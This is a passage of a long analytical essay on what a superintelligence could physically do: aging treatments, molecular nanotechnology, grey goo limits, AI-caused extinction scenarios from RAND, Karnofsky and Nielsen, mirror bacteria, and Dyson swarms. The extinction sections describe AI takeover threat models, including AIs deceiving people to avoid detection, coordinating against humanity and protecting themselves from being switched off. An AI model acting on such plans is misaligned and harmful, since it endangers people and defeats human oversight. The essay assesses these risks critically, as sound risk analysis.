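Critics of such limits reply that demographers have often been wrong about them. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the limit on life expectancy at about 65 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already passed it. In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that the highest life expectancy of any country had risen by almost three months a year for 160 years. This history is a good reason to distrust a fixed ceiling, but it doesn't show that the rise will continue at the same pace,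 and Olshansky's more recent data suggest that it has not.

Neither side's evidence bears much on a treatment for aging. Olshansky and colleagues call radical life extension implausible "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed", which is what a superintelligence would be trying to do. *Is Immortality Possible or Is Aging Inevitable?* interprets a 2021 study of primates similarly. Better surroundings let more individuals survive to old age but hardly changed how fast they aged, so further large gains would have to come from treating aging directly.

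### How would anyone know it had worked?

Nobody can confirm that a treatment lets people live to 150 until someone does. For a person treated at 30, that would take 120 years, and confirming Bostrom's average would take far longer. Researchers could find out much sooner whether the treatment had lowered the risk of death, though how soon would depend on what the treatment did.

Suppose 2,000 people aged 70 join a trial, and half of them receive the treatment. If it immediately lowered their risk of death to that of 62-year-olds, the trial would need about 65 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the Gompertz law, that many deaths would occur in about two years. If the treatment only slowed aging, so that the risk doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, the two groups would start with the same risk and their risks would diverge gradually. The same trial would take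 about ten years, or about five with 20,000 people.

A complete reversal would be obvious within a year. Among 1,000 people aged 80, about 50 would normally die in that time. If a treatment gave them the risk of 20-year-olds, probably one or none would. Researchers still wouldn't know how long the benefit would last, or whether cancers would appear 15 years later. Slow side effects are also a problem for ordinary clinical trials, but the problem is worse here because healthy people might take the treatment for decades.

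Researchers would save much of this time if they had a biomarker of aging, a measurement that reliably showed how a treatment had changed a person's risk of death. The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks. In 2013 the geneticist Steve Horvath used chemical marks at 353 places in human DNA to estimate people's ages, typically to within about four years. Later clocks are designed to predict illness, death or how fast a person is currently aging.

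A treatment could change a clock's reading without changing what the clock is supposed to measure, just as dyeing grey hair makes a person look younger but does not lengthen life. This risk is greatest for reprogramming, which directly alters the marks that the clocks read. Different clocks can also give different results. In a trial called CALERIE, volunteers tried to eat 25% less for two years. One clock indicated that they were aging 2 to 3% more slowly, but two others showed no significant change.

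A reliable biomarker of aging would let researchers see within months whether a treatment worked and start on the next version. The time spent on experiments that must run one after another might then fall from many decades to a few years. A superintelligence could start looking for such a biomarker immediately, using stored blood from people whose later illnesses and deaths are already on record, to find which measurements predict death. To learn whether changing a measurement also changes the risk of death, researchers would still have to treat people and wait to see how many died.

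## Could it build self-replicating machines from molecules?

Repairing aging cells one by one would require trillions of tools much smaller than a cell. The usual proposal for making them is molecular nanotechnology, which means machines built to atomic precision that can make other things, possibly including copies of themselves.

Many large claims depend on this technology because the machines could copy themselves. A factory that makes one machine a day has made 30 after a month, but if a machine and all its copies each make another copy daily, there are about a billion by then. A superintelligence with such machines could do without most of the mines, factories and workers that would otherwise slow it down. People who hope to clear out tumours or revive frozen bodies assume machines can multiply this way, and so do people who fear "grey goo", a swarm of replicators that consumes all life.

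Yudkowsky and Soares's website, If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an artificial red blood cell that the researcher Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It would be a diamond or corundum sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across, holding oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres. By his calculation, these spheres would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real red cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares expect problems with this design but think another could still carry oxygen far better than blood does.

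The technology has two versions, and the evidence for them is very different. The wet version is an improved form of biology that uses proteins, DNA and other soft molecules that work in water. The dry version has stiff parts, usually made of diamond or a similar material, and builds things by placing one or a few atoms at a time. The engineer Eric Drexler analysed the dry version in his book *Nanosystems* (1992), using only established science and generous safety margins. One of the designs is a set of gears with about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood.

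### The argument from biology

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in four steps that a superintelligence could build such machines:

1. Nature already has tiny machines that copy themselves and build to instruction. Many algae live on sunlight and double in 10 to 20 hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two. Inside every cell, ribosomes read genetic instructions and string together whatever protein the instructions specify.
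2. Evolution searches poorly. It builds complicated parts through small changes that each have to be useful at once. If a design needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 has all five.
3. Weak forces hold proteins in shape. Strong bonds run along each protein chain, but the forces that keep it folded are at least ten times weaker. Loosely folded molecules are easier to evolve, because a small change often leaves them working.
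4. A designer who can make several changes at once and use stronger bonds should therefore be able to build better machines, as engineers did when they built aircraft that carry far more than any bird.

They think ribosomes could be a starting point. Proteins already help make bone and wood, which are not protein, so specially designed proteins might make small tools that then make smaller and stronger ones.

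The first step is the most convincing, because we can observe algae growing. The second and third show that engineering can go beyond what life has achieved, but they don't show that a dry machine could copy itself. An airliner can carry more cargo than a bird, but it can't reproduce. Furnaces produced its metal and many factories made its parts, whereas a microscopic replicator would have to make all its materials and parts inside itself.

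Evolution may also be a better designer than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. They count only three freely rotating wheels in nature, but the blogger bhauth replies in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* that many other proteins use rotation, including some that unwind DNA. Bhauth also objects that strong bonds don't guarantee a strong object, because large pieces usually break where cracks spread. Large diamonds are not necessarily stronger than good wood of the same weight. Spider silk can withstand more tension than steel of the same thickness. A commenter answers that builders who controlled a material's fine structure could come much closer to the strength of its bonds. Another points out that a replicator living on sunlight would have little need for such strength.

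### The chemical objections

Other objections concern whether the machines could work at all, and most of them apply only to the dry version.

| Objection | Version it affects |
|---|---|
| Diamond grows through highly reactive intermediates, which would attack the machinery making them | Dry |
| Metal oxidises in air or water before the next layer of atoms can go on | Dry |
| Heat spreads too quickly at this scale to melt material in one spot, as a 3D printer does | Dry |
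| Small parts stick together if there is no liquid between them | Dry |
| A vacuum inside the machine would leak whenever materials went in or out | Dry |
| Nobody has position sensors the size of a protein, so a building arm could not tell where it was | Dry |
| Proteins and similar catalysts fall apart at high temperatures, which limits the reactions they can control | Wet |
| Cells already have scaffolding, internal transport and groups of enzymes that work together, so there is less to improve | Wet |
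| Growth stops when a scarce element such as iron runs out | Both |

The points about metal and melting barely weaken Drexler's proposals, which need neither metal parts nor melted material. The points about vacuum and sticking are more serious. A dry machine needs a clean interior, but it also has to take in raw materials and remove waste, and nobody has built a microscopic pump that could do this.

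Critics also say that heat would shake a building arm too much for it to place atoms accurately. If the arm has stiffness s, its tip typically wanders by about

√(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, a soft arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre wanders by 0.2 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which is more than the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm 100 times stiffer wanders by only 0.02 nanometres. Shaking is therefore a strong objection to an arm made of soft protein but a weak one to an arm made of diamond.

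The first stiff arm still has to be made. Ribosomes directly produce only soft materials, so Yudkowsky and Soares's route needs proteins that can make something much harder. Bhauth argues that proteins cannot make diamond. When an enzyme joins two carbon atoms, nearby groups of atoms stabilize the intermediate state, but a carbon atom in diamond bonds to four others, which leaves no room for those groups. One commenter first thought repeated enzyme reactions could build diamond, then conceded that it would be very hard. He still saw a few routes that might work, though all had problems. Proteins might also make some other stiff material, so the objection makes this route less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

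### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

Drexler debated the dry version in 2003 with Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering carbon molecules called buckyballs. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for people interested in preserving bodies for later revival, describes the debate and sides with Drexler.

Smalley had two main objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He argued that to control a reaction, a machine would have to control many atoms around the site at once, and that its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too thick to fit. He also argued that a finger might be unable to release an atom that stuck to it firmly enough to be carried.

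Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers. A tool would carry one reactive group of atoms and press it against a chosen place. The tool's shape and the strengths of the competing bonds would determine the result. He pointed out that ribosomes already bring molecules together in a controlled way. Smalley answered that anything able to control reactions so well would have to resemble an enzyme. He argued that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or silicon crystals.

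Smalley had not shown that rigid tools cannot direct reactions in a vacuum, and Drexler had no experiment showing that they can. Their exchange also left open how many different reactions a self-copying machine would need and how reliable each would have to be.

### How far atom-by-atom construction has come

In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. They moved the atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which passes a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the tiny electric current between the two. But xenon atoms barely stick to a surface, so pushing them around is much easier than making strong chemical bonds.

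In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle began working together to build with diamond, and hoped for commercial "nanofactories" by 2030. Their calculations suggested that Smalley's "sticky fingers" were a real problem. In one set of simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed to deposit a pair of carbon atoms in four trials out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time.

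The physicist Philip Moriarty, at the University of Nottingham, led the collaboration's only experimental team. After ten months the team had just a few blurred images of a diamond surface, partly because a damaged microscope tip is hard to restore on diamond. The team then moved to silicon, which is easier to clean and image, and made a tiny switch that the tip could flip. In 2023 Moriarty said nobody had yet used such a microscope to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

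Freitas and Merkle continued their work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Outsiders saw little of it because for years the company's researchers filed patents instead of submitting journal articles, according to *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by a team member. The company has since published several preprints, with Freitas and Merkle among the authors.

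Its method avoids an old difficulty with these microscopes, which is that researchers seldom know how the last few atoms of the metal tip are arranged. The company uses a flat silicon chip as the moving part, and tall, identical molecules standing on the surface below serve as both tips and tools. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers add carbon to the chip in four steps:

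1. They knock the iodine off one molecule with a voltage, which leaves its carbon pair highly reactive.
2. They line the molecule up with a chosen place on the chip and turn the voltage off.
3. They bring the chip and molecule together and apart again, a little closer each time, until the carbon has moved across.
4. They inspect the result with a fresh molecule.

In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) used such tools to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon in 27 of 28 trials. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) added material, placing a pair of carbon atoms where they wanted it in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They arranged nine pairs in an X, and added one pair to another to make a chain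 of four carbon atoms, the longest in the paper.

These experiments directly test the sticky fingers problem. As the chip pulls away, either the carbon's bond to the tool or its bond to the silicon can break. Calculations showed that the bond to the tool was slightly stronger, yet it was nearly always the one that broke. The result depended on careful preparation. Cowie and colleagues had covered the chip in hydrogen and removed just two hydrogen atoms, so the carbon had one obvious place to bond.

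Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that on bare silicon the same tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 recorded attempts. This supports Drexler's claim that the design of the tool can control the reaction. Biostasis goes a little further and calls the fat and sticky fingers design problems, at least in these few systems. That is fair for the reactions tested so far, but a replicator would need many more reactions.

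It would also need to be far more reliable. Cowie and colleagues built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. The chance of getting all four right is about 70%. If a tool built Drexler's 3,500-atom gears two atoms at a time, with 93% success at each step and no repairs, the chance of finishing without a mistake would be about 1 in 10⁵⁵. For an even chance, each step would have to succeed about 99.96% of the time. Repairs would make this easier, and Blue and colleagues found and removed a stray silicon atom that one operation had left behind.

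The work is also slow. A picogram of carbon, about the weight of a bacterium, contains 50 billion atoms, and a microscope that placed a pair every second would take about 800 years to assemble it. A fast-growing bacterium can copy itself within an hour because it has tens of thousands of ribosomes working at once. The carbon experiments took place in a near-perfect vacuum at 4 kelvin, although the silicon-removing tool also worked at 77 kelvin. Each tool deposits its carbon only once, and nobody has shown a tool that another machine can reload.

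All these results come from one company, so other laboratories need to repeat them. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) describes the carbon work as a step towards a molecular assembler, but not yet an assembler itself. AI may speed up the next steps. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (September 2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

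The wet version is much further ahead. Bacteria carrying a human gene have made insulin for patients since the 1980s, so people already use self-replicating machines to make a product they have chosen. Researchers can also fold strands of DNA into chosen shapes, which is called DNA origami. Dam (2026), in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics*, describes uses in sensors and drug delivery, but also problems with stability, safety, immune reactions and large-scale manufacture.

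### From one cell to a billion tonnes

Suppose a replicator weighs a picogram (10⁻¹² grams) and doubles every day. After t days, its descendants weigh

10⁻¹² × 2<sup>t</sup> grams

If a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram copied itself every day, and every copy did the same, their total mass would be about a milligram after 30 days, about a tonne after 60, and just over a billion tonnes after 90. Yudkowsky and Soares write that machines of the kind Drexler described could double every hour. At that rate, they would reach a billion tonnes in less than four days.

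But the formula only works while every replicator has all the energy, materials and space it needs. Many algae double about once a day in good conditions, yet they have not buried the Earth. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) writes that replicators that ate living things would be limited by the supply of energy and chemical elements, how fast they could spread, how much waste heat the planet could absorb, and resistance from other organisms and people. He assumes that building a kilogram of replicators takes about 100 million joules.

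We can use that figure to estimate when light would run short. Averaged over day and night, a square metre of the Earth's surface receives about 180 watts of sunlight, or 16 million joules a day. Replicators that captured a fifth of this, about as much as a good solar panel, could add at most roughly 30 grams a day to that square metre, however many were already there. Well-run algae ponds produce a similar amount. Once the replicators weighed more than 30 grams per square metre, they could no longer double daily. In a lake of one square kilometre, this would happen on about day 65. Replicators spread evenly over the whole Earth would reach the limit on about day 94, but spreading that quickly would be difficult.

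A shortage of nutrients could stop the replicators sooner. Lack of iron limits the growth of algae in large parts of the ocean, even where there is plenty of light. Living cells are roughly 1% phosphorus by dry weight, so a billion tonnes of dried cells would contain about ten million tonnes of phosphorus, around a third of what the world mines in a year. The replicators would have to find that phosphorus and compete for it with other organisms.

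Replicators with another source of energy could keep growing in the dark, but they would produce a great deal of heat. Using Freitas's figure for the energy needed per kilogram, a billion tonnes of them doubling every hour would use an average of 54 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and most of that energy would become heat. Three doublings later, they would use over 400 watts per square metre, more than twice the average sunlight. Replicators could avoid producing this much heat only by growing more slowly or using much less energy per kilogram.

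Freitas also considered a replicator that ran on sunlight and took all its materials from the air. Air contains plenty of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, so a shortage of iron or phosphorus would not limit such a machine. The computer scientist Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, doubted that anyone could build one from those four elements alone, because most of the larger designs at the time also needed metals or other heavy atoms.

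Yudkowsky and Soares cite Freitas's calculation that air-fed replicators could black out the sky and consume all life in less than three days. They consider this a middling estimate, because his cautious assumptions point in different directions, and they suggest that the true minimum could be anywhere from three hours to thirty days. Energy makes the shorter times doubtful. All life on Earth has a dry weight of about a trillion tonnes. Turning that much matter into replicators at 100 million joules per kilogram would take all the sunlight that reaches the ground for about two weeks, with none wasted. Finishing in thirty days would take nearly half of that sunlight. Machines that needed far less energy could go faster. Energy is a much weaker limit on darkening the sky, because a billion tonnes of replicators might be enough, and making them would take only a thousandth as much energy.

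### How plausible is each version?

Every living cell is a wet replicator, so such machines are possible. People already re-engineer bacteria and design proteins, and a superintelligence should be much better at both, which gives it a route to new kinds of replicator. How much faster than ordinary life these could grow is an open question. The physicist Jeremy England calculated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times the least heat that physics allows for its rate of growth, so there may not be much room to reduce that heat. Engineered cells could still do many jobs that no cell does now, because those jobs gave cells no reproductive advantage.

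No known example shows that the dry version is possible. Calculations based on established science support Drexler's designs for gears and other parts, and experiments have shown that a tool can place a few atoms where its operator wants them. Whether a complete replicator could work is still an open question. Nobody has a tested design that includes every tool, pump and energy source it would need, or knows how to get from a four-atom chain to a machine that copies itself.

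How plausible such a machine is depends largely on where it has to work. A dry factory could sit in a vacuum chamber and get its electricity and purified chemicals from ordinary industry, avoiding problems with leaks, oxygen and scarce elements. The factory could make Freitas's artificial blood cells without being able to work outside the chamber. Grey goo would need a machine that worked in the open air without industrial support, so it is considerably less plausible than the medical uses.

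Past progress is a poor guide to how long a superintelligence with many laboratories would need for the dry version. Moriarty's diamond project started in 2008 and the first carbon chain on silicon came in 2026, but very few people worked on the problem during those eighteen years.

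## Could it destroy humanity with technology we already understand?

Grey goo would need a machine that nobody knows how to build. A superintelligence that set out to kill everyone might not need it, because governments already own weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day. But existing technology might not be enough to kill everyone, and the superintelligence might have to invent something new. Whether it would ever want to do this is a separate question.

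### RAND's three scenarios

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of this question in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They did not ask whether an AI would attack, and they defined extinction as the death of every human being, so the collapse of civilisation did not count.

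The team came closest to ruling out extinction by nuclear war, and found no plausible way for an AI to cause it. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not reach all of the world's farmland. The dinosaur comparison is only a rough guide, because that impact spared many small mammals but killed nearly every large land animal.

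The RAND team was less sure about engineered disease. Past plagues have always left survivors, and a few thousand people could eventually restore the population. A designed disease might be far deadlier, but some communities would cut themselves off once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them too. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

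The clearest threat was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of these gases would leave nowhere to live. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible counterexample to the team's hypothesis, though it says AI's part in it is unclear. Heating the planet this way would be a large industrial project, as would cooling it with stratospheric aerosols, so other people would have a chance to notice. In 2018, for example, scientists monitoring the air found that someone was emitting a banned gas that destroys ozone, and they eventually traced much of it to eastern China.

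The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, both to get their help and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it

A superintelligence would be good at persuasion almost by definition. But whether it could control physical systems or keep running without human maintenance would also depend on what machines exist and who runs them.

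Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for an AI to cause human extinction, but that the possibility is not absurd. His team's hypothesis covered any tool an AI might use, but they examined only three. Another tool might work even if those three had clearly failed.

### Killing most people and killing everyone

A catastrophe that killed 99% of the world's eight billion people would leave 80 million alive, nearly as many as live in Germany. One that killed 99.99% would still leave 800,000, far more than the few thousand that Vermeer thinks could revive the species. The campaign to eradicate smallpox similarly had to stop every chain of infection, because a single missed outbreak could have started the disease spreading again.

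Isolation helps survivors because it makes their fates more independent. Suppose a catastrophe left 1,000 separate communities, each with a 1% chance of lasting. If their fates were fully independent, the chance that all would die out would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But this calculation is wrong if one cause affects every community at once, as extreme heat would, or if an attacker searches for the survivors. RAND's researchers also warn that a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

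Greater intelligence does not always make extermination possible. People have cleared rats from hundreds of islands but never from a continent, although they are much cleverer than rats and have wanted to be rid of them for centuries. This is only weakly reassuring, because people have never made killing rats their main goal, and they avoid methods that would poison their own food and water. A machine that needed neither food nor water would have less reason to avoid those methods.

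The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns the public about such dangers, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND used the wrong threshold, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. The paper argues that an AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, as slowly as it chose.

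This is a good reason not to treat RAND's result as a limit on what an AI could conquer. The Dutch example is less convincing. The German army had been fighting its way through the country for several days, and an AI would need something equivalent to that army. The Dutch also had reason to expect that most of them would live if they surrendered, while people who expected to be killed anyway would have much less reason to give up.

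### Is harm easier than healing?

In one way, harming people is much easier than curing them. Relatively few arrangements of a body's parts work, so a doctor has to be precise, while almost any large disturbance does damage. Drug developers also need their patients' consent and years of trials to find out whether a treatment does more good than harm, and an attacker can skip both. A superintelligence might therefore be able to do enormous harm well before it could cure Alzheimer's disease.

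Much of this advantage disappears when the goal is extinction, because that leaves so little room for error. A 99% success rate would be a triumph for a drug, but an attack that killed 99% of people would fall short of extinction and leave survivors who knew what to expect. Doctors can also try again, with patients who want the treatment to work, while an attacker could not rehearse the whole plan and would face resistance.

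In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that this resistance could be much stronger than people assume. He is responding to a well-known scenario in which AI kills everyone within a few years. Buterin points out that the extraordinary technical progress assumed in the scenario would give the defenders better technology too, so defences that seem unrealistic today might become practical.

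The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, is less hopeful. New threats often call for a response from the whole of society, and he thinks technology can easily advance faster than institutions can respond. He compares the problem to fire, which is much easier to start than to defend against. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. The comparison also partly supports Buterin, because large cities now seldom burn down, though they took a long time to develop the building rules, materials and fire services that prevent it.

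An AI that attacked humanity would also endanger itself. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people run the power stations, mines and factories that supply them. RAND's researchers thought this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. Even an AI that did not care about its own survival would probably have to keep running long enough to kill the people who survived the first attack.

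Robots could eventually remove this obstacle. A separate RAND paper warns that a software update may one day be enough to put millions of robots in the service of an AI-enabled adversary. But to replace people, the robots would also have to generate power, repair one another and make new chips, year after year. No known physical law forbids this, since human bodies already do all these jobs, but nobody has built an economy that runs without people. A superintelligence could therefore kill most of humanity if it gained control of existing weapons. To kill everyone, it would probably also need automation that engineers understand in outline but have not yet achieved.

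### Could human-level AIs do it by numbers?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.

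Training such a system would take far more computing than running one copy of it. Its owner could therefore use the same amount of computing to run a great many copies:

copies running for one year = computing used in training / computing one copy uses in a year

Using another researcher's estimates of these two amounts, Karnofsky gets several hundred million copies, which is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than 1,000 times the number of people Google or Intel employs. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, and their number might reach billions. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation over the internet, and who would be dangerous even if none of them was a genius.

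The obvious objection is that people could switch the computers off. Even if each copy used as little power as a human brain, 300 million of them would need six gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. Karnofsky accepts that depending on computers would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks so many of them would probably find a way to protect themselves.

Karnofsky's argument also depends on the AIs working together. Many companies and governments will have AIs, and some of those could help defend people. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power would not help if the AIs all coordinated against humanity. In a 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that coordinating across different companies might be one of the AIs' main obstacles. If it is, Buterin's defenders have a better chance, because some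 of their AIs would still be working for them.

Large numbers of AIs are also less useful for physical work. Millions of expert advisers could still depend on clumsy helpers, as the 2026 laboratory trial with novices suggests. Karnofsky makes a reasonable case that a serious threat to civilisation would not require superhuman invention, but outnumbering people would not by itself let AIs reach every survivor.

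### Does anyone have to name the weapon?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a planner much better than its opponents would find some way to win, and that people cannot expect to know in advance what it would be. They would therefore not expect to settle the matter by examining weapons one at a time. If they are right, people would not be much safer even if RAND had ruled out all three of its scenarios.

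Nielsen gives three reasons why the missing details are weak evidence of safety. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he calls them persuasion paradoxes:

1. The best proof that a disaster is possible would be a detailed way to cause it, but publishing one would create the danger.
2. A really convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster, so it might never happen.
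3. If a person can describe a method in full, the method does not need superhuman intelligence.

The lack of a published method for destroying humanity may be only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a workable method exists and that none does. Suppose also that if one existed, there would be only a 10% chance that anybody had found and published it. Hearing of no such method should then lower their estimate that one exists from 50% to about 47%. The 10% is invented, and a higher figure would make the lack of a published method more reassuring. But no figure would make that lack a reason to think a method more likely to exist. Nielsen says that his paradoxes make it hard to argue well on either side.

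Nielsen is most worried about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. He suggests leaving AI aside at first and asking whether the laws of nature allow one. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, for example, a crystal called ice-nine turns any water it touches into more of itself, and the oceans freeze. Some people reply that if real water could do this, random collisions would have produced the crystal long ago. Nielsen finds that only partly reassuring, because a designer could make an arrangement of molecules that would almost never arise by chance.

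Tiny self-copying things can transform a planet, as bacteria did on Earth. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a kind of photosynthesis that released oxygen, which probably poisoned many other organisms. The change took a very long time.

A cheap recipe for human extinction is an open possibility by the standards used for other claims. Nielsen thinks it very likely that such recipes exist and that a superintelligence would find them, but admits that well-informed people have very different intuitions. He also accepts that a planner who needed a new biological discovery might have to wait for experiments, as a doctor would.

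### Can anyone test this argument?

An argument that does not depend on any particular method is hard to refute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the case for an AI catastrophe cannot be tested. They published the essay through their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. But they raise a real problem. Defenders of the argument can dismiss a failed scenario because a cleverer mind would find another, and can dismiss evidence from present AI because it is not clever enough. That makes it hard to see what evidence could count against the argument before it was too late.

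Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to answer the complaint that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their book's website, they write that if they played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, they could not predict its moves but could easily predict that it would win. Similarly, they say, the cleverer an AI is, the harder it is to foresee its steps, but the easier it is to foresee that it will reach its goal.

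The Stockfish example shows that a prediction can be reasonable even when nobody can fill in the details. But people are confident about Stockfish because chess programs have played a huge number of games, and both sides start with equal pieces. A superintelligence has no such record, and it might start in a much weaker position, with people controlling the electricity and the factories. A version of the chess program Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, but nobody knows how large a disadvantage a superintelligence could overcome in the real world.

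A Lawfare review of the book says that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how such a contest would end, and perhaps cannot. That seems right for the contest as a whole, though researchers can test parts of it. They can measure how well AIs plan over long periods, persuade people or control machinery, and poor results would count against a near-term threat. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. Both findings help show how far present systems are from the abilities RAND listed, though neither shows what a superintelligence could do.

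### A danger worked out on paper

People can sometimes identify a danger before anyone can create it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

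Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The scientists concluded that many defences of people, animals and plants might therefore fail against mirror bacteria. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control them either. The scientists thought the harm could be extremely widespread, though they did not claim that it would kill everyone. They estimated that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

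The warning is based on known chemistry and biology, including experiments with individual mirror molecules. Nobody has tested a whole mirror bacterium, and making one to test would create the organism the scientists fear. They may have overlooked something. For example, mirror bacteria might find too little food outside the laboratory to spread far.

Nuclear physicists have made both good and bad predictions of this kind. Nielsen recalls that in 1946 they investigated whether a hydrogen bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because an ingredient they thought was inert took part in the reaction.

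The mirror bacteria warning gives some support to Nielsen's view that nature allows serious dangers nobody has noticed yet. Human scientists found this danger by thinking about biology they already knew, and a superintelligence could search for others much faster. The warning has also had the effect his second paradox describes. Some of the scientists who issued it had hoped to create mirror cells, and gave up that goal when they understood the risk.

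## Could it take stars apart and reach other galaxies?

Mirror bacteria are hard to assess on paper because their effects depend largely on how living things would react, but some far larger projects are easier to assess. The energy needed to lift a planet's rock into space, for example, depends mainly on the planet's mass and radius, which astronomers know accurately, while a cure for a disease depends on thousands of processes in the body, many of which nobody has measured. Such a calculation can show that enough energy exists for a project, but not that anyone could build the machines.

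| Project | Main physical principle | What nobody has built |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding the Sun with collectors | Gravity keeps each collector in orbit | Factories in space that turn rock into collectors and more factories |
| Removing gas from a star | Fusing hydrogen releases far more energy than lifting it takes | A way to lift the gas, and a reactor that burns ordinary hydrogen |
| Running a computer on a star's power | All the energy it uses must leave as heat | A computer and radiators larger than a planet |
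| Sending probes to other galaxies | Speeding up and slowing down take energy and momentum | A launcher, a braking rocket and a machine that copies itself on arrival |

### A swarm around the Sun

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 100 trillion times the world's electricity generation, and nearly all of it goes into empty space. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might capture its star's energy with a "spherical shell". *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, explains that he meant a swarm of separate collectors, because a solid sphere would be very unstable.

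The instability follows from Newton's law of gravity. A uniform hollow sphere and a star inside it exert no net pull on each other, so after a slight push the sphere would drift until it hit the star. *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (McInnes, 2025) found that a sphere could stay in place if it enclosed the smaller of two bodies orbiting each other, but did not consider whether any material would be strong enough.

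Separate collectors in orbit avoid this problem, but they could crash into each other, because orbits that cover every direction tend to cross. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates that the time before a typical collector in a disordered swarm is hit is roughly

orbital period / fraction of the star covered

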